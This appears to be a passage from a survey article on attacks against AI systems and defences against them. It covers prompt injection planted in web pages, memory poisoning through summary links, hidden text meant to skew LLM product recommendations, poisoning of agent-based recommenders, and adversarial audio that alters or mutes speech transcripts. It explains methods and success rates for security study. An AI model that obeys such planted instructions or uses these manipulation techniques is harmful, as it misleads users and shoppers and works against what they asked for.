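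The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. The search also left out most social media and could easily miss unusual wording. An instruction disguised as an ordinary request to a human reader, like the one in EchoLeak, might not have matched any of the search phrases.

Sewani reaches a more alarming conclusion in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, that attackers are actively using prompt injection across the web. He bases this on ten examples, which the security company he works for published on 22 April, according to Forcepoint's *X-Labs* page. One was an instruction for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another directed them to a donation link, and a third contained a command that would delete what looks like a backup folder. But he documents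 only the planted text, and gives no case in which an assistant obeyed it or a person lost money.

Some of his examples look more like jokes. One that he classifies as a sophisticated denial-of-service attack asks the assistant to write a poem about corn instead of answering. Another requests a secret key but also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition. These cases fit better with Google's explanation that most of these pages come from individual owners running experiments or pranks. The payment instructions are harder to dismiss, because they are easy to plant and a single agent that follows them without checking could make the effort worthwhile.

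An assistant's protections determine what happens when it reads such a page. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a laboratory test by the same company in which a hidden instruction took over an undefended email summariser every time.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to rank instructions, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a document. The training examples include documents with planted instructions, and the model learns to treat these as part of the content. This needs no extra software and doesn't slow the assistant down. But it only makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, and a model that applies this training too broadly may refuse to act on legitimate requests, such as those in a manager's email.

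A filter checks outside text before the assistant reads it. EchoLeak got past one because the same sentence can be a normal request to a person and an instruction to an assistant. Ravia adds that good examples of real injections for training such filters are scarce. Filters can also interfere with legitimate work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results from AgentDojo, which tests an agent on banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, with instructions planted in some of what it reads. Under attack, the agent completed 61% of users' tasks with no defence but only 32% with a detector.

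Two simpler defenses did better on this score. Repeating the user's request after the outside text raised the share to 70%, and marking the outside text as untrusted gave 66%. These figures understate what agents can do, because in some tests the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the details of a bill it had to pay. They also count a user's task as finished even if the agent obeyed the attacker as well. *PromptArmor* (2025), which proposes another filter, reports that attacks on an undefended agent in AgentDojo succeeded 55% of the time.

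Nassi and colleagues estimated that combining filters, confirmations and separation between agents would make attacks on Gemini "unlikely". They assumed, but did not test, that an attacker would then need months of work, expert knowledge of AI and a cluster of powerful processors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them.

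Google doesn't expect to fix indirect injection permanently, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). The company told Nassi and colleagues that internal tests had validated its new protections, but their paper's summary of its statement includes no failure rate. Even a low rate can leave many victims. If an assistant obeyed one planted instruction in 1,000, an attacker who sent 50,000 invitations could expect about 50 successes, and sending more takes hardly any extra effort.

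### Limiting what outside text can trigger

Developers can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what those injections can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose assistants built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and it recommends agents with narrower abilities.

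Google's confirmation requests are a mild version of this approach. The agent can still propose opening the windows, but the user has to agree. The protection weakens if requests come so often that people approve them without reading.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates planning from reading. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the date of the next board meeting in their email and add it to the calendar. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the mailbox, extracts a date and creates the entry. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the emails and returns the date. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the attack fails because no step in the program sends anything. A malicious email can still supply a false date. The design also works poorly for tasks such as doing whatever a manager's email asks,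 because the right plan depends on text that the planning model doesn't receive.

CaMeL also creates extra work for developers. An ordinary agent can read a search result and work out how it is organised, but CaMeL's planner has to write the program before any results arrive. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the system needed full descriptions of every tool's output in advance to be reasonably useful. The paper describes providing them as a modest, one-time job.

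Defences may also reduce how many tasks agents complete. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares defences on five models. Attacks mostly succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases against defences built into the system around the model, such as CaMeL. But even without an attack, agents with these defences completed between about a quarter and two-thirds of their tasks, depending on the model and the design. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, completed 63% with no defence.

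The design is more expensive for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. On 17 such tasks, with up to five attempts at each, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL increased the text the models read by about 64% and the text they wrote almost 35-fold. Even with a fixed plan, a fake button or advertisement on the screen can lead such an agent to click in the wrong place. Adding checks against this raised the cost of the commercial models from $5.40 to between $11.57 and $18.37.

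## Getting a chatbot to recommend a product

On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to influence what visitors' assistants would later recommend, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined emailed links to AI assistants. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that told an assistant to remember the company, usually as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, in fields such as health, finance and legal services, and one of them sold security products.

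### From a button to later advice

Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a link can open the assistant with a request already filled in. The links behind the buttons contained a request to summarize the page, which the visitor wanted, followed by an instruction to remember the company, which the visitor could easily miss.

If the assistant follows the instruction, it saves a note, which the software adds to the model's input in later conversations. Assistants keep such notes so that people don't have to repeat that they prefer short answers or are working on a certain project. Suppose a finance director clicks one of these buttons in March and asks in May which cloud provider her company should use. The model receives her question together with a note that one provider is the best choice for large firms. By then she has probably forgotten the button, and the note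 looks like her own preference.

Training a model to rank the user's instructions above those in documents doesn't help here, because the instruction arrives as the user's own message.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, or how often a note changed a recommendation. The effects varied between assistants and over time, and researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviour previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers counted only links in emails, so many more companies may have such buttons on their websites. Adding one takes little skill because free software generates the links. Its promoters advertise it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a page to rank higher in search results). Some of the 31 companies may have installed it without knowing whether it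 worked.

Some prompts only instructed the assistant to cite the company in future, while the most aggressive were written to store whole paragraphs of sales copy. Even the milder prompts could have side effects if the company's site has a comments section, because an assistant that trusts the site may also trust what strangers write there.

### Memories planted without a click

A hidden sentence on an ordinary web page could have the same effect. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a page about travel disruption. Invisible text on the page names an agency as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant stores this as a fact and sends the user to that agency a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

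The scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have tested persistent memory poisoning. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker only asks an agent ordinary-looking questions, worded so that the agent stores a misleading record of the exchange. According to TechRadar, more than 95% of attempts on three small models planted the record, and more than 70% produced the intended behaviour. A later paper on agents that handle health records cautioned that these figures came from idealised conditions. The attack harms other people only if the agent uses one memory for several users. *MemoryDojo* (2026), which follows planted text through many sessions, found that one poisoned observation can affect an agent's behaviour in later sessions. How often the agent retrieved the text, and whether it acted on it, differed substantially between memory systems, so a result for one assistant is weak evidence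 about another.

### How a language model ranks products

A seller can also influence a recommendation through the product's description. When someone asks a shopping assistant for a coffee machine, the assistant retrieves perhaps ten descriptions, and its model writes a ranked list from them. Apart from what it learned about the brands in training, the model depends on text that the sellers wrote.

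Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, calculated what a seller should add to a description. They looked for the added text $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z}\; -\log p\big(\text{target listed first} \mid s,\, d_1,\dots,\, d_t + z,\,\dots,\, d_n,\, q\big)$$

Here $s$ is the operator's instructions, $q$ is the shopper's request, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the product descriptions, and $d_t$ is the target product's description. They used the gradient to replace one token at a time, much as Eric Wallace and his colleagues had done to find universal triggers, and the result was similar gibberish.

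The test used Llama-2, an open model from Meta, with ten invented coffee machines and a shopper who wanted an affordable one. Without added text, the model almost never recommended a $199 machine. After 100 rounds of replacements in the added text, it listed that machine first, above cheaper ones. An $89 machine usually came second and never first without added text. With added text it usually came first, though finding that text took about 1,000 rounds.

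Both results held only while the products stayed in the same order in the input. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled them, the text improved the expensive machine's rank in about 40% of 200 trials and made no difference in nearly all the rest. It lowered the cheaper machine's rank about as often as it raised it. The text became much more reliable for both machines when they also shuffled the products while searching for it. But the attack still required access to the model's weights, and a search program had to have already selected the product.

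Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked commercial services with plain-language instructions. They built web pages for invented cameras, hid an instruction to recommend one of them, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for advice. Without the instruction, Bing recommended both of two comparable cameras every time. With it, Bing recommended the rival camera less often, so the attacker's camera was recommended 2.5 times as often as the rival. Against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the instruction raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

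Explicit instructions worked best in search, but greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. Repeating the shopper's wording also helped. For example, a page claiming to offer "the best camera to buy" did well when someone asked for the best camera.

The invented pages ranked too low to appear in normal searches, so the team told the assistants to look on the team's website. The figures therefore measure what happens once an assistant has found the page. In one test without this help, the team added a footnote to its research group's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, saying that the page was the only reliable source about the group. Some assistants repeated this claim, and Bing and the AI search engine Perplexity often left out the group's main website, although it was the top search result.

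If one seller uses hidden instructions to get a chatbot to recommend its product, the others have a reason to follow. Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete and varied how many of them used hidden instructions. A seller gained by using them whatever the others did. Yet when all four did, each got fewer recommendations than when none did, and Claude 3 Opus often declined to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, and it also hurts shoppers, who have no say in it.

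### What newer tests found

Most early studies used their own products, prompts and measures. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared 15 methods on the same 729 items. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the new name for SEO aimed at language models.) They measured how far an item moved up its list as a share of the distance from last place to first:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

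where $r$ is the item's rank and $L$ the length of the list. Gibberish optimised on the model's own weights, including text from Kumar and Lakkaraju's method, gained only 0.013 to 0.031, which on a list of ten is less than a third of a place. Asking a language model to rewrite the description in a more persuasive or authoritative style gained up to 0.125, or about one place. The most effective method tried out additions on the working ranker and kept those that helped.

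The gibberish did badly because the attacker had prepared it using different ranking instructions from the ranker's. Shops don't publish their instructions, so this is the more realistic test. The result suggests that a seller who writes good copy is a greater threat than one who has the model's weights. But Nimase and colleagues also found that changing only the evaluation script could change a method's measured gain five-fold, and the rankers they tested were small or fairly old models.

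More recent models can be vulnerable because they check claims carefully. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, added a true statement to one of seven product listings, such as that the product "does not contain blizyester", a substance that doesn't exist. An assistant that looks up blizyester finds only what the attacker has published, such as pages linking it to dementia. The assistant may then mark down the other six products because their listings don't say they are free of it.

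The team tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on beauty products, supplements, jobs and rental homes. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the altered listing higher in most categories. GPT 5.4 and the Grok models mostly did not, probably because they were trained to give search results less weight than the user's words. Among models from the same company, stronger ones were more likely to search for the unfamiliar word. If the search found nothing, the listing usually did about as well as before, so a seller risked little by trying.

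Davidson and colleagues supplied the search results themselves, so they did not show that a planted page would reach the assistant. One plausibly could, because few or no other pages would mention an invented word. Such a gap in search results is called a data void, and Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship was another example.

Attackers can also alter a product's photograph so that a model represents it internally as something else. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested this with a photograph of a cheap watch, altered to match a $10,000 Rolex. Every model tested recommended the watch, although all of them had previously chosen its competitor. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, recommended a watch made of candy as "more premium" after the researchers matched its photograph to an Apple Watch in the same way.

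### Changing tags instead of ratings

Some recommenders build a profile of each user from the descriptions of items they liked, find items with similar text and let a language model put them in order. Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, attacked such a system by changing only the short tags on films. They wanted to promote rarely seen films and demote popular ones, using tags with a high score

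$$A'(t,i)=\log\!\left(\frac{P(t\mid \text{target group})}{P(t\mid \text{original group})}\right)\times s(t,i)$$

where $s(t,i)$ measures how well tag $t$ suits film $i$. To demote a popular film, the attacker picks tags that are common on obscure films but still plausible for this one. If a tag is ten times as common on obscure films and its fit is 0.5, it scores about 1.15.

The data covered 365 users and 3,079 films from MovieLens. With five tags chosen separately for each film, the hit rate for popular films fell from 32.3% to 28.1%. For rarely seen films, which the attack was supposed to help, it fell from 9.1% to 4.5%. These rates are consistent with a test set of only 66 cases for rare films, in which case hits would have fallen from six to three. Drawing all the tags from one common pool backfired, raising the rate for popular films to as much as 43.8%.

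Nazary and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare films' "inherent resistance to manipulation", but did not test a cause. One likely reason is that a popular film already appears on many lists, and any tag that makes it less like its fans' other favourites can push it off some of those lists. A rare film has to overtake many others, and giving it popular films' tags moves it into the most crowded part of the catalogue. Fake ratings, by contrast, move obscure items most easily.

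The researchers also suggest that having a language model write fuller descriptions and tags would be a partial defence, mainly for films of middling popularity. But they found that even with the generated text, altering a single tag per film cut the popular films' hit rate from 37.5% to 19.8%.

### Recommenders made of communicating agents

In some experimental recommenders, every user and every item has its own language-model agent with a written memory. After a user's agent compares a few items, it and those items' agents rewrite their memories. A false idea planted in one item's description can enter the memory of a user's agent and spread from there to the memories of other items' agents.

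Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how the pattern of connections affects this in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, a RecSys conference paper. They simulated 100 users, put a quarter of the agents on each side under an attacker's control, and varied how many items a user considers in each round and how many users there are per item. The table gives their results for one attack that spreads false ideas, with and without a defence that looks for suspicious agents and cuts off their messages.

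| Items per user in each round | Users per item | Honest user agents contaminated, without → with defence | Honest item agents contaminated, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31.6% → 3.3% | 56.6% → 59.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 32.2% → 5.9% | 62.5% → 47.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 30.3% → 5.3% | 75.0% → 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 22.4% → 3.9% | 48.0% → 42.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 30.3% → 11.2% | 76.9% → 56.4% |

More connections mainly hurt the items. If each user considers $k$ items and there are $\rho$ users per item, an item meets $\rho k$ users per round on average. If the attacker controls a quarter of the users, the chance that an item meets at least one of them is roughly $1-0.75^{\rho k}$, which is 25% for one contact and 68% for four. Users also met more bad items as $k$ rose, but their contamination hardly changed. They also met more honest items, which gave the model opportunities to correct itself.

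The result depends on the attack. In an attack that extracted private details from users' memories, considering two items per round instead of one made the leak clearly worse, while a third item added speed but little else. When agents rewrote their notes, false ideas in well-written text survived, but misspelt or slightly altered text tended to disappear. Systems built on newer models were harder to attack. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the defences made the recommendations worse, and the results may differ on a service with millions of users.

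### When marketing becomes an attack

Sellers have long written for whoever decides what customers see. Search engines encourage some forms of optimisation, such as descriptive web addresses, and prohibit others, such as keyword stuffing. On this view, writing a clearer product description for a language model is the same practice applied to chatbots. Nestaas and colleagues point out that matching a page to people's searches counts as good practice in search engine optimisation (SEO), so it would be odd to call it an attack just because the reader is a chatbot. Kumar and Lakkaraju describe their method as a "more benign" use of adversarial techniques than theft or physical harm. A ban on persuasive text would also require someone to decide which product descriptions are too persuasive.

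One argument for calling it deception is that the shopper has asked for advice and believes the assistant is giving it. A person who wants an affordable coffee machine and gets a $199 one because of a string of gibberish has received worse advice, with no sign that anything interfered. Microsoft compares the memory links to adware, software that installs itself on a computer without proper consent and keeps showing advertisements. SEO also mostly raises the ranking of the seller's own page, whereas text aimed at a language model can include an instruction to ignore a competitor.

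Whether a seller hides the text often distinguishes an attack from advertising better than whether the text is meant for a person or a machine. A seller who would be happy for customers to read the text is usually just advertising, even if a machine reads it first. A seller who uses white text on a white background, or puts an instruction behind a summary button, is hiding it from them. The button would be fairly harmless if it were labeled "Save us as a preferred source" and the assistant asked before saving, because the user would then have chosen something like a bookmark.

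The blizyester listing is harder to detect because its text is visible and true, and it would comply with a shop's rules against false claims and attacks on competitors. The deception is in the web pages that explain the word, so someone has to judge the listing and those pages together.

### Memory controls, source separation and audits

Users of Copilot and most other assistants can read and delete saved notes, but many never open the settings, according to TechRadar. An assistant could catch the problem earlier by asking for confirmation before saving a note. It could also refuse to save anything from a prompt that arrived in a link. This would barely inconvenience users, since those who want a note saved can type the request.

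The software has to record where each prompt came from. Forcepoint proposes storing every memory with its source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" and companies new to the assistant would raise the score. A memory that contradicts an existing one would be held until the user decides. A plainly worded false statement about a familiar company could still score low, and once stored it would look like any other fact.

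Keeping sources separate is less effective for ranking, because the model can't compare products without reading what the sellers wrote. Operators could have it rank only on checked facts such as price and capacity, but shoppers would lose details that matter to them. Nestaas and colleagues discuss a certified defence that processes retrieved pages separately and combines the answers. This suits questions with one right answer, such as who is president, but it is unclear how to apply it when each page advertises a different product. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) calls for checks on the origin of item text, which would help against outsiders who alter a listing but not against its owner.

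A shop can also inspect descriptions before ranking them. Nimase and colleagues had a language model judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking system. On average, the model could distinguish the descriptions produced by every effective method from ordinary ones. But when it was set to flag only 6% of the original descriptions, the trial-and-error method and several of the strongest rewrites kept most of their gain.

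An audit can test a text's effect directly. *Visual Inception* (2026) removes one stored memory from a recommender agent, runs the agent again and compares the results. If the finance director's assistant stops favouring the same cloud provider once the note is gone, the note was probably responsible. Because answers vary from run to run, an auditor would need several runs for each memory. Ten runs without each of eight memories, plus ten with all of them in place, come to 90 runs for one recommendation, which is feasible for an investigation but too slow for every question.

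Removing one memory at a time can also miss duplicates. If she clicked two of the provider's buttons and the assistant saved two notes, deleting either one leaves the other, and the recommendation may not change. Testing every combination of eight memories would take 256 versions.

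## Altered recordings that change a transcript

An attacker can make a speech recogniser output a sentence that nobody spoke by adding faint noise to a recording. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did this with sentences they chose. The best earlier attack on ordinary recordings could only replace a phrase with one that sounded similar. They attacked DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser, and had its weights because Mozilla had published the version they used.

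DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames a second. For each frame it calculates a probability for every letter, for a space and for a "blank". To get text from a sequence of frames, the software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. Many sequences therefore give the same text. Over three frames, the word "no" can come from *nno*, *noo*, *no–*, *n–o* or *–no*, where the dash is a blank. Each of these is an *alignment* of the letters with the frames, and the probability of the word is the sum over all of them:

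$$\Pr(t\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(t)}\;\prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $t$ is the text, $\Pi(t)$ the set of its alignments, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ the probability that the model gives in frame $i$ to the symbol that alignment $\pi$ puts there. Suppose the probabilities of *n*, *o* and blank are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first frame, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the second, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the third. The five alignments then have probabilities of 0.108, 0.144, 0.072, 0.108 and 0.054, which add up to a probability of 0.486 for "no". Because the sum covers every alignment, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance when each letter should occur.

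The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of this probability. Carlini and Wagner looked for the disturbance $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

The first term keeps the disturbance quiet, the second makes the chosen sentence more probable, and $c$ sets their relative weight. The condition limits the loudest point of the disturbance relative to the loudest point of the recording. Each time the search found a disturbance that produced the chosen sentence, it lowered the limit $\tau$ and continued, until it could find no quieter one.

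They used 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings, and chose ten incorrect transcripts to aim for with each. All 1,000 attempts produced the chosen transcript exactly. On average, the disturbance peaked 31 decibels below the speech, or at 2.8% of its amplitude. Most were between 15 and 45 decibels below (18% to 0.6%). A refined loss function lowered the average to 1.3%, but those recordings worked reliably only on a simpler decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame.

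The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as chosen sentences, by adding noise at about 10% of the music's amplitude. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easiest and took noise at less than 0.6% of the recording's amplitude. But the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on the panda image failed to produce a chosen sentence. It assumes that the loss falls linearly as the input changes, which is true in a speech recogniser only for small changes.

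### Hiding the change from listeners

People can hear these disturbances if they pay attention. An attacker can hide the changes better by adding sound that the human ear can't pick up. *Dompteur* (2021) explains that each pitch has a threshold of hearing in a quiet room, and that a louder sound raises the threshold for nearby pitches. This effect is called masking, and MP3 files are small partly because the software discards masked sounds. An attacker can use the same thresholds to decide where to add sound.

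In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to attack Kaldi, a toolkit popular with researchers. They let the disturbance exceed the threshold by a set margin and measured the word error rate against the sentence they wanted Kaldi to transcribe. With no threshold, the error rate was about 2% after 500 rounds of adjustment. It was 36% with a margin of 20 decibels and over 100% when the disturbance had to stay within the threshold. At the 20-decibel margin, the rate rose from 36% to 64% when they spread the target sentence evenly over the recording instead of fitting it to the most suitable moments.

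Their highest success rate, 98%, was for speech with a margin of 40 decibels. It comes from a more generous test, in which they allowed up to 5,000 rounds and stopped at the first exact transcript. The lowest rate, 91%, was for music with no margin.

In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners transcribed the recordings. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. In a second test, listeners who could compare the versions usually rated the original's sound quality higher.

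Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to a change that people can't hear. They attacked Lingvo, a more modern recogniser, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{\,p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\;0\,\}$$

$K$ is the number of frequency bands, $p_\delta(k)$ is the strength of the disturbance in band $k$, and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold that the original recording creates there. If the threshold is 40 decibels, a disturbance of 35 decibels adds nothing to the sum and one of 46 adds 6. The team first found a quiet disturbance that worked and then applied the penalty, because including the penalty from the start rarely succeeded.

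All 1,000 of their recordings produced the chosen sentence. They then asked 80 people online to listen through headphones. Asked whether a single clip contained any background noise, 19% said yes for the originals, 23% for the new attack and 66% for Carlini and Wagner's. The new attack was easier to spot next to the original, which a victim would rarely have. In that comparison, listeners picked the original as the more natural clip 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

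### Loudspeakers and rooms

In these attacks, the attacker feeds the altered file directly into the recogniser. If a loudspeaker plays it instead, the microphone also picks up echoes. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further arrives about a hundredth of a second late, which is 160 measurements at the usual rate of 16,000 a second. The microphone therefore records a sum of shifted copies, and a disturbance that depended on exact values at exact moments no longer works. In simulated rooms, the success rates of Carlini and Wagner's recordings and Qin and colleagues' hidden ones both fell to zero.

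The remedy is to include the room in the search:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,\ell\big((x+\delta)*r,\;t\big)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ describes how a room delays and weakens each echo, and $*$ adds the resulting copies together. The attacker doesn't know the victim's room, so the search averages the loss over many random ones. Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms to prepare the recordings and 100 others to test them. Lingvo transcribed the attacker's chosen sentence exactly in 63% to 65% of cases. In the same rooms, it transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences without a mistake.

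But every listener could now hear noise in the recordings. When the team applied the masking penalty again, 83% of listeners still heard it, compared with 6% for clean speech. The penalty also worked for only 81% of the recordings, and those succeeded about half the time. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) averaged over simulated rooms in a similar way and made the speech recogniser Kaldi transcribe chosen sentences in several real rooms, even without a direct path between loudspeaker and microphone. They did not need to measure the rooms. CommanderSong, a 2018 attack that hid commands for voice-controlled devices in songs, also worked through the air, but its disturbance was louder than that of Schönherr's earlier attack on the same recogniser, which did not have to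 work through the air. CommanderSong's signal-to-noise ratio was 15.3 decibels, against 21.8 for the earlier attack's best setting, which means the disturbance had 17% of the original sound's amplitude instead of 8%.

### Recognisers the attacker cannot inspect

The attacks described so far need the recogniser's weights. An attacker targeting an image model can often do without the weights by preparing the attack on a surrogate model. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found in their survey, *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, that this seldom works for speech when the attacker uses gradients. Most earlier papers hadn't tested transfer, and most that tested it reported failure. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a case in which targeted attacks did not transfer even between two copies of DeepSpeech2 that differed only in the random numbers used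 at the start of training.

One likely reason is that the attack has to get every part of a sentence right, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to cause one wrong label. If each of 30 letters independently had a 95% chance of transferring, the whole sentence would transfer only 21% of the time.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the survey's conclusion that such attacks "almost universally fail". It reports recordings prepared on DeepSpeech that also fooled Microsoft's commercial recogniser. The paper attributes earlier failures to disturbances that contained only weak traces of the target phrase, not to anything inherent in speech recognition. The examples prove that attacks can transfer between systems, but they provide less evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with a sentence and a service picked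 in advance.

Later work supports the idea that the search method affects transfer. Carlini and Wagner kept lowering the disturbance's volume until it barely worked on one model, which made it likely to fail on others. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) kept the volume limit fixed and randomly switched off parts of the surrogate during the search, so that the disturbance could not depend on any one part. Both changes greatly improved transfer between recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) adjusts the disturbance to match basic acoustic features, which different recognisers are more likely to share. It reports significantly better transfer to two commercial services and an open model.

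*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that commercial devices have been targets since at least 2020, when the Devil's Whisper attack used substitute models against them. If the operator uses a public model, an attacker can download the same weights and doesn't need the attack to transfer from a substitute.

### Whisper and two kinds of noise

OpenAI released the speech recogniser Whisper, including its weights, in 2022, and developers soon built it into captioning and other software. It comes in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. OpenAI trained the English-only versions on 438,000 hours of speech, and the multilingual versions on those plus another 243,000 hours. The variety of the training data makes Whisper unusually good at handling accents, unfamiliar subjects and background noise.

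Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether Whisper copes with adversarial noise. In one attack they tried to cause as many errors as possible on 75 audiobook clips, and in another they tried to make the model transcribe 17 clips as the same fixed sentence. They compared Whisper with a model from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on audiobooks.

| Model | Word error rate, clean | With random noise as strong as the speech | With adversarial noise at 40 dB | Chosen sentence written (of 17) | Average signal-to-noise ratio for chosen sentence |
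|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 | 37 dB |
| Whisper base, English | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 17 | 38.7 dB |
| Whisper medium, English | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 13 | 40.5 dB |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 | 26.6 dB |

For the largest Whisper model, adversarial noise with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels) did slightly more damage than random noise at the speech's full amplitude. Whisper's small multilingual model, which has about one and a half times as many parameters as SpeechBrain's model, handled random noise far better, but adversarial noise at 40 decibels caused almost the same share of errors in both. Training on a huge variety of recordings had made Whisper robust to the noise it was likely to encounter, but that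 is little evidence of robustness to noise calculated to exploit it.

The disturbance had to be louder to make the larger multilingual models output the chosen sentence. Multilingual training may help models resist the attack, but the sample is so small that a single clip changes the success rate by six percentage points. The paper also states that only attacks above 30 decibels counted as successful, which doesn't fit the largest model's average of 26.6.

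Multilingual versions of Whisper identify the language before transcribing, and an attacker can target that step alone. Olivier and Raj used noise at 45 decibels to make the medium model misidentify other languages as English, Tagalog or Serbian. For Armenian and Lithuanian, in which Whisper had little training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages. For English and Italian, the rate rose by 16 to 60 percentage points, except that attacks on English speech had no effect when the target language was also English. They also computed a universal perturbation from 70 sentences, which raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points in every language when added to new recordings.

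Each of the other disturbances works on only one recording, and finding one that produces a chosen sentence takes about 25 minutes for the medium model. These limits rule out attacks on live speech, but someone who wants a platform's automatic filter to miss hateful speech in a video has the file and plenty of time before uploading it.

### A sound that ends the transcript

Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time, like a chatbot, and stops when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text. No spoken word corresponds to this token. Raina and colleagues looked for a sound that does. They wanted one short segment $\tilde x$ which, played before any recording $x^{(j)}$, would make the end marker the most probable first token:

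$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\prod_{j=1}^{J}P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid \tilde x\oplus x^{(j)}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the segment comes before the recording. The attacker therefore doesn't need to match the segment to the speech, and can play it before anyone has spoken. The segment lasts 0.64 seconds, is quieter than ordinary speech and probably sounds like static.

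The team computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. On new audiobook recordings, these sounds produced an empty transcript between 97.8% and 99.7% of the time. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, the failures averaged 43 words instead of 17, and the attack still removed many of the words. The team used only audiobooks to compute the sounds, but the same sounds also produced empty transcripts for over 90% of lectures, television programmes and volunteers' recordings.

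The sounds worked less well in other uses. Whisper can also translate foreign speech into English when given a different task token at the start. In this mode, the sound for the tiny model silenced at least 94% of recordings in French, German, Russian and Korean, but the sound for the medium model silenced 10.5% of the French recordings and 50.7% of the German ones. A sound computed for one model is also unlikely to silence another. An attacker can compute one that works on several models, but has to include them all in the search.

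Someone worried that an eavesdropper will transcribe their calls could use muting to protect themselves, playing the sound at the start of each one. Muting also hides abuse from a moderation system.

### Noise, compression and second opinions

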